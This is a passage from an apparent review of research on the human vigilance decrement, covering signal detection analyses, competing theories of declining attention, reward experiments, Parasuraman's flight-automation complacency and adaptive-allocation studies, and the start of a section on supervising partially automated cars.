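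Two later studies used pairs of probes whose separation varied, much like the dots in the example. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) reports two online experiments. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley and colleagues hid the probes in moving visual noise and showed 40 pairs a minute to make a loss of sensitivity more likely.

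| Study | Participants | Caution | Lapses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani, 2021 | 99 | Increased | Increased | Decreased |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2023 | 553 | Increased | Increased | No clear change |
| Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023 | 102 and 192 | Increased | Increased | No strong evidence either way |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 2026 | 356 | Increased | Increased | Decisive evidence against a decrease |

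The studies' results agree on caution and lapses but not on sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggested that the 2021 participants had to remember a standard and that their memory of it may have become less precise. This explanation fits Parasuraman's finding that d′ falls in successive tasks, but it means the fall could reflect poorer memory rather than poorer eyesight or perceptual judgment. It does not easily explain the 2026 result, because those participants also had to decide whether a separation exceeded a set value, and did so at a rate well above Parasuraman's boundary.

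In a 2026 reanalysis of an earlier study that had apparently found a loss of sensitivity, McCarley and colleagues attributed the loss to a model that did not suit the data. This can happen, for instance, when people sometimes lapse and miss easy signals, but the researcher fits a curve that has to reach 100% detection. The curve can accommodate those misses only by becoming less steep, which looks like lower sensitivity.

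*Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a brief conference abstract, reported a preregistered replication. Greater caution and more lapses again accounted for most of the decrement. McCarley and Yamani took part in this study and in three of the four in the table, so the evidence comes largely from one group of researchers. The analysis by Román-Caballero and colleagues is the main independent check.

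### A watch over numbers

People who monitor computer systems often judge numbers or text, while most vigilance experiments use lights, sounds or shapes. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers looking for malicious activity on a network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit readings appeared. The readings averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. One set in five was malicious. After a short practice session, participants watched for 12 minutes and pressed the space bar to report an attack.

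The researchers chose this task because earlier experiments with symbols were hard to interpret. Whether two digits differ by at most one, for example, has a definite answer, so mistakes are probably slips or guesses, which do not fit a theory based on uncertain evidence. The same could be true of deciding whether a llama has four legs. With the network readings, even an attentive person will make mistakes because the two ranges overlap. The highest possible d′ is 1 for someone who uses only one reading and 2 for someone who averages all four.

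The 180 people in the analysis showed hardly any decrement. From the first four minutes to the last, hits and false alarms each fell by about one percentage point, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Average response time was 819 milliseconds at the start and 816 at the end.

Gyles and colleagues then used a model similar to the psychometric curve to see whether opposing changes had canceled out. The lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "attack" during a lapse. These two changes alone would have lowered the hit rate by 1.4 points, but people also estimated the average reading slightly more precisely, which would have raised it by 1 point. The threshold for reporting an attack did not change, perhaps because people had been told in the instructions that the dividing line was roughly 500 and could remember that number.

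The estimated guess rate suggests that the lapses were not all daydreaming. It was 70% at the start and 56% at the end, so people pressed the space bar on most of the items they were supposedly not attending to, whereas a daydreamer would normally press nothing. Some of these presses may have been late responses to the previous set of numbers, since the researchers credited each press to whatever was on the screen at the time. However, the average lapse rate of about 6% closely matches an earlier study in which people, when interrupted and asked, said they were off task 6.09% of the time.

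Other experiments with numbers have found much larger declines. Gyles and colleagues cite one in which the hit rate dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Target prevalence was 2% or lower in that experiment, compared with 20% in their own. The two tasks also required different arithmetic, so prevalence may not fully explain the difference. Still, the contrast makes it risky to assume that people who watch numbers or text for rare problems will maintain their performance as well as these 180 participants did.

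### What researchers still dispute

Few researchers now doubt that watchers often become more cautious, or that a drop in d′ calculated from hits and false alarms can be misleading. Good evidence also suggests that lapses become more frequent. Researchers still disagree about whether people who are still attending become worse at telling signals from other items, and in which tasks.

Parasuraman's 1979 experiments are still among the better evidence that sensitivity can fall during a watch. All four groups of listeners became more cautious about reporting signals, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the group that had to compare rapid sounds with a remembered one. Lapses of attention could explain that fall if they were especially common in this group, but his analysis did not estimate how often they occurred. Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to conclude that no kind of watch reduces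 sensitivity. They recommend comparing the types of task again with methods that avoid the known artifacts.

A drawback of these methods is that researchers need many responses to fit a curve, so they tend to use frequent signals. Signal prevalence was 20% in the 2023 online experiments, against about 0.7% on Norman Mackworth's clock. At a conference in 1976, the psychologist Donald Norman suggested a similar change, altering vigilance tasks so that people would make more false alarms. Jerison objected that the scarcity of false alarms might be a sign that signal detection theory was the wrong theory of vigilance, and that a task designed to produce them might no longer capture what makes a long watch difficult.

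## Why performance falls with time on watch

Psychologists used to think watching was easy work and attributed the vigilance decrement to low arousal from having too little to do. In 2008, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching is demanding and that the effort uses up attention. Other researchers think that watchers stop attending because the work is dull, lose control of their attention, find better uses for it, or learn how rare signals are.

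### Exhausted attention or too little to do

According to the depletion theory, a watcher draws on a limited supply of attentional resources to judge each item, and an unbroken watch leaves no time to replenish it. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that these resources serve particular executive processes, which direct thought and action, and are not the same as general willpower. If the theory is right, watchers should report a high workload, and their performance should decline faster when the task is harder. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which harder tasks did produce steeper declines. Lack of sleep, which would leave a watcher with fewer resources at the start, also seems to make the decline worse.

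In the 1990s, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed a theory with the opposite predictions. They thought that as a repetitive task becomes routine, the watcher withdraws effort and responds without thinking, a state known as mindlessness. Workload should then be low, and the most monotonous tasks should produce the steepest declines. To encourage mindlessness, they reversed the usual task, so that people pressed a key for every ordinary item and had to hold back when a signal appeared. Those who described themselves as absent-minded on a questionnaire did worse.

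Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, compared the usual task with the reversed one. For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Every three seconds, they saw a part for a fifth of a second. Each part was drawn as a large green dot with a smaller dot on each side. One part in twenty was damaged, which meant that one of its small dots was too far from the center. Half of the students pressed a key to reject each damaged part. The other half pressed it to accept each good part and did nothing when a part was damaged.

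Detection declined in both groups. Their workload ratings were almost identical and far higher than those of other students who had spent four minutes sorting cards. Both groups ended the watch more distressed and less engaged than the general population, and more worried about their performance than when they started. People responding mindlessly should not have found the task so taxing. The reversed task also produced a smaller decline than the usual one, although Robertson's group had designed it to make people less attentive.

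These ratings are better evidence against mindlessness than for depletion, because forcing oneself to attend to something boring can be hard work even if no resource runs out. The smaller decline in the reversed task is also hard to interpret, because a student who briefly stopped responding would have received credit for rejecting whatever part was on the screen. Students doing the reversed task rejected 15.8% of the good parts, about 30 every ten minutes, compared with 3% in the other group. Grier and colleagues attribute these errors to a conflict between pressing and holding back, but inattention could also have caused them.

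Other experiments suggest that watchers can have too little to do. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when doing two tasks at once, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. Both theories could be partly right if the best level of demand lies in between. In one experiment, performance declined under low and high demand but stayed steady under intermediate demand, although researchers have not always replicated this.

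### Mind wandering

Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed the resource-control theory in 2015. They assume that total attention stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping attention on a task requires executive control, which weakens during a watch, so more and more attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Mind wandering should therefore increase as performance declines.

Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, tested this with 310 students, who did a ten-minute version of the reversed task online. They saw single digits and pressed the space bar for every digit except 3, which came up about 5% of the time. At 15 points during the task, they rated where their attention had just been, from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

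Schwartzman and colleagues found that students' accuracy fell by about 7% from the first third of the task to the last, while their average mind-wandering rating rose from 1.44 to 1.82. Response times became about 45% more variable. Accuracy fell more in students whose mind-wandering increased more (the two trends correlated at −0.48). The researchers measured accuracy with A′, but d′ gave consistent results.

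The size of that correlation is doubtful. It depends on the variance of the students' accuracy trends, which the published table lists as negative, and a variance cannot be negative. Each third of the task also contained only five 3s, so each student's trend was based on very little data. The response times provided more data, and their variability correlated with mind wandering at 0.38.

Even a reliable correlation between mind wandering and errors would not show that mind wandering caused the errors, since a student might start daydreaming after giving up on doing well. In a doctoral dissertation, Robison found that people who could earn early release from the experiment were more motivated and their minds wandered less, but they performed no better.

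The evidence on executive control is also mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found a small correlation between declining control and declining detection, and another in which control did not decline. They also say the theory does not clearly explain why control should weaken. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people put in less effort because they adjust to the low chance of a signal.

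### Better uses of attention

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, propose that people weigh a task against whatever else they could be doing. The brain can apply its executive processes to only a few tasks at once, so a person who uses them to keep watch cannot also use them to plan a vacation. The opportunity cost of watching is the value of the best alternative. In this model, people feel that cost as effort and give the watch less attention, even though no resource has run out.

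People can always daydream instead of working on a task, and daydreaming is immediately rewarding. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort during a simulated workday, explains two predictions that follow from this. The first is that if the reward for a task is fixed, continuing becomes less and less worthwhile as time passes. The second is that a demanding task has a higher opportunity cost than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming on the side. Steeper declines on harder tasks are therefore compatible with both opportunity cost and depletion.

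In *Inattention over time-on-task*, Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) had participants watch a series of letters for about 20 minutes and press a key whenever a letter matched the one before. The researchers also gave them a tempting alternative, a video of a talk about magic that appeared above the letters and that they could turn on or off at any time. About half of the participants were told that they could leave early with full credit if they did well enough. The paper covers two studies, one that reanalyzed data from 157 people in a laboratory and one that tested 284 people online.

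In both studies, hits still declined among people who hoped to leave early, but more slowly than among the others. False alarms were too rare to show whether sensitivity or caution had changed. Participants in the online study also rated their motivation nine times during the task. Motivation fell in both groups, but more slowly in the group with the incentive. The incentive did not make the task more interesting or enjoyable.

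The results for the video are less clear. In an earlier analysis of the laboratory data, the typical participant played the video during about 212 of the 468 letters without the incentive and 15 with it. Drody and colleagues report that the incentive also slowed the increase in video watching over time, but their statistical models show no significant increase in the group without the incentive in either study. The online study excluded about a third of its recruits for very poor performance. It excluded a larger share of the group without the incentive (38% against 29%), which may have made the groups look more alike than they were.

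Drody and colleagues argue that people should become less willing to take on a second activity as their resources run out. But in their previous experiment, the share of people playing the video rose from about 18% at the start to 37% at the end. Depletion could still explain this if tired people play the video for relief because following a talk is less work than comparing letters.

### Whether rewards stop the decline

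A large enough reward should keep people attending if they withdraw attention because a watch is no longer worth the effort, but it should not help if their resources have run out, and might even have made those resources run out sooner.

Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, used a ten-minute task in which photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a key for each city but not for mountains, which made up 10% of the pictures. They started with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain, so the amount still at stake shrank as the task went on. In the other, pressing for a single mountain with a green border would cost them the whole $18. The researchers told them it could appear at any time, but always showed it after the ten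 minutes they analyzed.

Each experiment had 18 participants, who did two ten-minute tasks. The table shows how d′ changed per minute.

| Experiment | First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 (not significant) |
| 1b | One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 2 | No reward | −0.11 | One large loss | −0.003 (not significant) |
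| 3 | One large loss | −0.03 (not significant) | One large loss | +0.02 (not significant) |

In the first experiment, both kinds of reward raised average d′ above that of unrewarded people in an earlier study. Small losses did not stop the decline, but the threat of one large loss stopped it in all three groups that had already done the task once. Of the two groups new to the task, d′ fell in one and did not fall significantly in the other. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task may use more resources, so depletion could still play a part. The groups were small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

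Esterman and colleagues take the result as support for opportunity cost, because the $18 at stake stayed constant. However, participants may have become more alert as the minutes passed without a green border. The experiment so far shows that a strong incentive can prevent a decline for ten minutes, but it does not show that a constant incentive is enough.

Most other incentives have slowed the decline without stopping it. *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention* (Garner, Shuman and Robison, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants were told that its length would depend partly on their performance. Their responses still slowed over time, but less than those of the other participants. Performance also declined less when Robison and Nguyen (2023) turned a reaction-time test into a game against two computer opponents, whether or not players earned points.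 By contrast, the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA, 2021) describes experiments by Robison in which performance declined every time and a cash bonus or early release made little difference.

Offering a reward late in a watch tests depletion more directly. Esterman and colleagues describe a study by Hopstaken and colleagues in which participants' performance declined over two hours and their pupils responded less to each item. When the researchers then offered a reward, both recovered. This is hard to explain if the participants had no resources left.

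A more elaborate depletion theory could explain why a late reward improves performance. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a proposal that some brain cells store glycogen, a reserve of sugar, which the brain uses only when a task seems worthwhile. If so, the benefit of a late reward should be brief. Hemmerich and colleagues mention rewards that improved performance only briefly, but they say that researchers still need to establish whether these reserves affect vigilance at all.

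### Learning how rare signals are

One of the earliest theories attributes the decrement to expectation. Practice sessions often contain many signals, so people may begin a watch expecting too many. As they learn how rare signals really are, it makes sense for them to demand more evidence before reporting one. If a watcher wants to make as few errors as possible, whether misses or false alarms, the best criterion is

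c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence that the watcher expects and ln is the natural logarithm.

The checkpoint officer started the shift with a d′ of 2.49 and a criterion of 0.40. That criterion would be best if about 27% of bags contained weapons. The more cautious officer's later criterion of 0.83 would be best if about 12% did. At the true prevalence of 2%, the best criterion would be about 1.6, and an officer using it would find only 37% of weapons. A real officer should be less cautious than that, because missing a weapon is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

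Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment that fits this theory. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. These signals appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the group. The criterion rose slightly during the session, and rose more when signals were rarer, while d′ stayed the same.

Changed expectations cannot be the whole explanation. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, half an hour of rest restored performance, although people were unlikely to have forgotten how rare the signals were. When people returned days later, their performance declined again, even though they should have known what to expect. Changed expectations also do not directly explain why lapses increase, unless people who expect few signals also pay less attention, as Thomson and colleagues suggest.

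### Hancock's critique

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement is iatrogenic, a medical term meaning caused by treatment. In his view, researchers produce it by imposing an artificial monitoring task on people who would not have chosen it. Grier's experiment illustrates his point, since the students took part to satisfy a course requirement, handed over their watches and cell phones, and knew only that the session would last no more than 90 minutes.

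Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. This answers the objection that the decrement exists only in the laboratory, but imposing the task could still be part of the cause, because soldiers and security guards do not choose their watches either. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite evidence in support of Hancock that people do better when they control the pace of a task. However, Esterman's participants did not choose their task or its pace, and once they had practiced it, the prospect of losing $18 was enough to prevent a decline. An imposed watch therefore does not always produce a decrement, at least over ten minutes.

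### Which explanations can hold together

Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the decrement, and several of the theories are compatible. Learned expectations could make people more cautious while something else causes their lapses. The mind-wandering theory fits well with the opportunity-cost theory, since daydreaming is one of the activities that compete with the watch. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines the energy that effort requires, the appeal of other activities, limits on how much the brain can process at once, and a gradual weakening of the processes that sustain effort.

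The theories differ mainly on whether people whose performance has declined could still do well given a good enough reason. Kurzban's theory implies that they could, while a simple depletion theory implies that they could not. Researchers could test this by offering a large reward late in a long watch and then continuing the watch for another hour. If only the value of the task matters, performance should recover and stay high for as long as the reward is at stake. If a reserve is running down, the recovery should be partial or brief.

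Another test would keep the watch the same but change the alternatives. Drody and colleagues describe an experiment by Tam and Inzlicht in which people who had to stick to a single video were more bored if they had previously been free to switch between videos than if they had not yet had that choice. If the same freedom to switch before a watch made performance decline faster, that would support the opportunity-cost explanation, because the watch itself would use no more resources.

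Mind wandering increases both when people lose control of their attention and when they redirect it to something more rewarding, so these two explanations are harder to tell apart. Schwartzman and colleagues propose varying the mental load and the reward separately to see which affects mind wandering. If people's minds wandered more and more even while they were trying to concentrate for a large reward, that would support the theory that control fails. To test learned expectation, researchers could tell people how often signals really occur and let them practice at that rate until their criterion settled. Any later rise in the criterion would need another explanation.

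## Watching flight automation for a failure

Unlike the watchers in Norman Mackworth's experiments, airline pilots have other tasks that need their hands and eyes, and their automation deals with many faults before they notice anything wrong. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues at the Catholic University of America in Washington began to test people under these conditions. Parasuraman had earlier studied which vigilance tasks reduce sensitivity. The US Navy and NASA funded the new work.

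### The simulator task

Participants used a personal computer to do up to three tasks at once, each in its own window. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the center of the window. In the fuel task, they kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that moved fuel from supply tanks. Occasionally a pump stopped working for a minute. In the third task, they watched four gauges that showed engine temperature and pressure.

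The pointers on the gauges normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in ten minutes, one pointer began to wobble around a point above or below the middle, which meant that the engine had a fault. When an automatic routine detected the shift, a red warning light came on and the routine fixed the fault in four seconds. The critical signal was a fault that the routine missed. In that case a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that gauge.

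After a correct press, the pointer returned to the middle and stayed still for a second and a half. If nobody pressed the key, the program cleared the fault after ten seconds. Participants could see when they had caught a failure, but someone who was busy with the fuel pumps might never learn of a miss. Mackworth's loudspeaker messages, which kept detection steady for two hours, had announced misses as well as correct detections.

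### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman's group suspected that people become complacent when automation always behaves the same way. They took this idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people often form a fixed view of something when they first encounter it and keep that view if nothing disturbs it. Automation that missed the same number of faults every ten minutes, even a large number, would give people no reason to reconsider their view of it.

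Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each completed four 30-minute sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks. For some participants, the automated routine caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) and left two for them to catch. For others, it caught nine in every block (56.25%) and left seven. For the rest, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also said that the routine was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

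Detection did not differ significantly between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups in the first block, but it did in every later block. It passed 80% in the variable-reliability group after the fourth block and stayed low in the constant-reliability group. A later paper by the same researchers, in Morrison's collection *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (1993), reports average detection of about 32% under unchanging automation, compared with more than 75% when people watched the gauges without automation.

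In both conditions, the routine left participants an average of 4.5 faults per block. Someone who caught 80% of these would miss about one fault every ten minutes, and someone who caught 32% would miss about three. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off without warning to simulate a total breakdown, so participants had to catch all 16 faults themselves. Those used to constant reliability then caught more than before, but still fewer than the others.

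The experiment also made several simpler explanations unlikely. Tracking and fuel management were equally good in both conditions, so the variable group did not detect more failures by neglecting its other work. Response times were also similar, so it did not trade speed for accuracy. The number of failures does not explain the difference either, because people whose routine constantly missed seven faults per block had the most failures to detect, yet did no better than people whose routine missed two. However, if the researchers divided the participants evenly, only about six people had each constant level. With two failures per block, six people produce only 12 observations per block, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

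*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) included a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 people. This time the participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable. The shifted pointers were therefore easy enough to see for someone looking at them.

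### Infrequent checks or a decline over time

The detection rates give a rough idea of how often people may have looked at the gauges. Suppose an operator glances at them at regular intervals and always recognizes a shifted pointer. A fault is visible for ten seconds, so if the glances are T seconds apart and T is more than ten, the chance of catching it is 10/T. A detection rate of 80% then requires a glance every 12 or 13 seconds, while 32% corresponds to one about every 31 seconds. People actually look at irregular intervals and sometimes overlook a shifted pointer, but infrequent glances could explain the low detection rate without any loss of eyesight or judgment.

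It is less clear whether one glance every half minute is complacent. The researchers had asked participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, and there was no penalty for missing a fault. To show that people checked too rarely, an experimenter would have to record where they looked and work out how often they should have looked. Parasuraman and his colleagues inferred complacency from detection rates alone. Their best evidence is that the groups had very different results even though they received the same instructions and their automation had the same average reliability.

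The result fits infrequent checking better than a loss that builds up during a watch, although its timing resembles a vigilance decrement. Parasuraman and colleagues write that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes of automation, close to the half hour in which most of the loss on Mackworth's clock occurred. But much of the gap widened because the variable group improved. The constant group stayed at a low level through four separate sessions, whereas Mackworth's participants recovered after half an hour of rest. The researchers needed to compare the same failure early and late in a session to find out whether time on task mattered as well.

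### One failure in half an hour

Critics of vigilance research have long complained that laboratory signals are unrealistically frequent. The complaint applies even more to this simulator, whose automated routine failed to detect two engine faults every ten minutes, a rate no airline would accept. If people missed so many failures despite constant reminders that the routine was unreliable, they might do even worse with a system that rarely failed. But the frequent failures might have caused people to miss them, for example by adding to the workload.

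Loeb and Binford (1970) had already addressed the complaint for ordinary vigilance tasks. They gave listeners only one signal per session and still found that detection was poorer later in the watch. A decline therefore does not depend on a long series of signals. Because the listeners had no earlier signals to respond to, it also cannot come only from the effort of responding or from responses going unrewarded.

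Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested whether people were more likely to miss an automation failure late in a session than early. Each 30-minute session contained one failure, in either the first or the last ten minutes. One group did all three simulator tasks, another watched only the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the three-task and simple-task groups, more people detected the failure when it came early than when it came late. Those who watched only the gauges detected it equally well in both periods.

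Two of the groups showed a vigilance decrement, including one whose task resembled a pilot's work. This is stronger evidence of a decline than the earlier experiments gave, because only the timing of the event changed. Participants could not have learned during the session how often the routine failed, since they saw no failure before the one being tested. But after 20 uneventful minutes, they could reasonably have expected fewer failures and spent more time on the fuel pumps.

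People who did all three tasks were also worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine faults under manual control. Automation may not be the cause. If faults were more frequent under manual control, as in the earlier experiments, the prevalence effect alone could have lowered detection of the single failure. An experimenter could separate the two causes by adding a group that did all three tasks manually and encountered only one engine fault in half an hour.

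### Why watching only the gauges produced no decline

Molloy and Parasuraman found a vigilance decrement in a simple monitoring task and in a busy one, but not in the task that most resembled pure supervision. This conflicts with a common view of automation, that the worst job is to watch a machine with nothing else to do.

One possible reason is that people who watched only the gauges had nothing else to look at. If a fault stayed visible for ten seconds, as in the earlier experiments, they could look away briefly without missing it. People who also had to track a target and manage fuel could see immediately when they fell behind on either task, whereas the gauges usually looked normal whether or not anyone checked them. As the session went on, their attention could easily shift toward the tasks that seemed to need it. The opportunity-cost theory predicts this shift, but it would also happen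 if people were simply trying to do well on the tasks that give visible results.

People also did the simple task on its own, so competition between tasks cannot explain why detection fell on it. The displays may differ in how well they hold attention, since four moving pointers give a watcher something to scan. Some experiments have found that performance holds up best at intermediate levels of demand, and Adams and his associates had also found little or no decrement with complex displays. Alternatively, detection may have fallen because the simple signal was harder to see. In Mackworth's work, performance hardly declined when the radar echo was bright.

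Finding no difference in detection between early and late failures also does not prove that there was no decline. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who watched only the gauges caught nearly all the failures, which left very few misses to compare. Suppose they missed only three failures, all late in the session. If equal numbers of failures occurred early and late, all three misses would fall in the same half by chance about a quarter of the time. It is therefore safer to conclude that people who only watch the gauges detect most failures than that they never get worse.

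A single-failure design is realistic, but it needs far more people than one with many signals, because each session produces only one hit or miss. One result is also too little to give a useful estimate of an individual's sensitivity or caution. Someone who missed the late failure might not have looked at the gauge, or might have seen the pointer move and decided it was still within the normal range.

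### Do pilots do better?

Most participants in these experiments were not pilots. In Morrison's collection, Parasuraman and three colleagues compared eight experienced pilots with 12 nonpilots on the same three tasks. The pilots detected about 70% of the engine faults when they monitored the gauges themselves, and about 55% of the routine's failures once the routine took over. They did better than the nonpilots under automation, but their performance fell in the same way.

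The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and adds that simple practice does not cure it. The constant-reliability group illustrates the second point. Its members spent 100 minutes with a routine that kept missing faults, which should have been plenty of time to learn not to rely on it, but their detection rate remained low. However, eight pilots are too few to show how much expertise helps, and the gauges on a personal computer did not much resemble the instruments the pilots knew.

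### Handing the task back for ten minutes

People found the faults easily when they did the whole job themselves, so Parasuraman's group tried giving it back to them temporarily. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which control of a task moves between person and machine as conditions change. In Morrison's collection, the group describes an experiment in which 18 nonpilots did the three tasks for three 30-minute sessions, or nine ten-minute blocks in all.

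In the control group, the routine monitored the gauges throughout. In a second group, everyone took over the gauges for the fifth block, in the middle of the second session, and then returned them to the routine. The researchers called this model-based allocation because they expected people in general to be monitoring poorly by then. In a third group, people took over in the fifth block only if their own detection rate had been too low (performance-based allocation).

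All three groups detected about 35% of the routine's failures during the first four blocks. After the manual block, detection averaged about 62% in the two adaptive groups, significantly higher than in the control group. The method the researchers used to decide who should take over made little difference. Pilots who had a manual block also detected more failures afterward than pilots who had not. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy later confirmed in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996) that both methods improved monitoring.

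The benefit faded with time, so participants in a longer follow-up took over the gauges twice, in blocks 5 and 8 of 12. They detected failures significantly better after these interventions than before them. The researchers suggested that regular manual periods could eliminate poor monitoring "for an indefinite period of time". That claim goes well beyond the evidence from two manual blocks in two hours, but the follow-up shows that a second manual period can renew the benefit.

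It is not clear why the manual block worked. It gave people practice with the gauges, reminded them what a fault looked like and interrupted their routine. It may also have changed what they expected. During those ten minutes they had to deal with every engine fault, not just the few that the automation missed. If they came to expect more faults, they had reason to look more often and to respond to weaker evidence. That expectation would fade after the automation resumed and faults for them to catch became rare again, which matches the temporary benefit.

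A rest break is a less likely explanation. The 35% average included the first ten minutes of the second session, so starting a new session had apparently not restored detection. But the control group continued with the automation during the fifth block. To find out whether the manual work was necessary, the researchers would have needed another group that rested for those ten minutes, and perhaps one that watched a recording of the gauges with many obvious faults.

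### What a manual period costs

During manual control, however, the operator loses the automation's help. Suppose that in a ten-minute block with 16 faults, the automated routine catches 14 and the operator catches 35% of the other two, for a total of about 14.7. An operator who watches the gauges manually and detects 75% of the faults catches only 12, so the manual block adds almost three misses. If detection of the routine's failures then rises from 35% to 62%, the operator catches about half a fault more in each later block. The improvement would have to last 50 minutes to make up for the manual block.

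With the less reliable routine, manual control catches slightly more faults. The routine catches nine and the operator catches about 2.5 of the other seven, for a total of 11.5. A manual operator would catch 12 and then do better in the blocks that followed. For automation as reliable as a real aircraft's, manual periods must be justified by something other than the total number of ordinary faults caught, such as readiness for a rare failure with serious consequences. A crew could also choose a quiet time for manual control, when a missed fault would matter less.

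Switching between manual and automated control may be harmless if it is not too frequent. In another experiment in Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, people alternated between the two every ten minutes. They performed a task about as well after taking it back as they had before giving it up. The groups were again small, with six people for each automated task.

In another experiment in Morrison's collection, the tracking task switched to automation for two minutes at a time when either the participant or the computer triggered it. Performance was worse when there were more switches, though the decline seemed smaller when participants controlled the switching. These results were preliminary, and people who were already struggling may have requested automation more often. A separate experiment tested whether participants should be able to refuse a manual period after their detection rate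 fell below 57%. Early results showed no clear advantage to letting them refuse.

### Recent experiments

More recent work also shows that measures of performance do not always decline together. In the 90-minute autopilot study by Ficarella and colleagues, 12 participants had to notice when the autopilot made a significant change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and then judge whether the change went in the same direction as the one before. They responded more slowly after longer waits, but their accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout the session and, if anything, they responded slightly faster as it went on.

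The participants' eyes nevertheless suggested that they were becoming less alert. They blinked more often and for longer as time passed. After long waits, they blinked a little less but moved their eyes less often and looked at each place for longer. Their responses were only about a quarter of a second slower after a 92-second wait than after an 8-second one.

The steady accuracy is weaker evidence against a vigilance decrement than it appears, because Ficarella and colleagues left out the changes to which people did not respond. These would have counted as misses in the simulator experiments of the 1990s. The researchers put them at about 10% of trials, but the 1,533 responses they analyzed are only 84% of the 1,824 that 12 people could have given. If people failed to respond more often as time went on, the accuracy figures would not show the decrement. Participants also had a short break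 halfway through, which may have helped them, and the autopilot acted often enough that each person had to make about 150 judgments.

In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) tested 123 students in two experiments that combined two manual tasks. Participants used a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a target moving across a driving simulator's screen. At the same time, they watched letters on a second screen and pressed a foot pedal for every letter except X. Each session lasted about 12 minutes, and the letters came at different speeds.

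In the first experiment, participants responded to about 98% of the letters that required a press, and this rate stayed steady while they did both tasks, but their responses slowed throughout the session. When an X appeared, they correctly withheld the press only about 71% of the time. At the fastest and slowest letter rates, this success rate and d′ both improved at first and then declined. At the medium rate, both stayed level. Steering also tended to improve early on, and at the slower letter rates it then worsened. Rann and Almor attribute the early gains to practice, which can hide a decrement that has already begun.

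This experiment has limited bearing on how well people detect automation failures, because 80% of the letters required a response and neither task was automated. A steady hit rate is not surprising when people press the pedal most of the time. But an experimenter who had recorded only hits would have concluded that nothing changed in those 12 minutes, although responses were slowing from the first blocks onward. Molloy and Parasuraman's comparison of early and late failures, by contrast, measures whether people catch the one event that matters, but shows little about how their attention changed before it.

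## Supervising a self-driving car

A car with partial automation steers itself, holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails or encounters something it cannot handle. SAE International, an engineering organization, calls this Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). These systems can fail without warning, so the driver may have to notice the danger unaided.

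A driver supervising a self-driving car has little to do compared with the participants in Parasuraman's flight simulator. However, an engine fault in that simulator stayed visible for ten seconds, while the driver may have only two or three seconds to respond to a hazard on the road.

### Experiments with a simulated car

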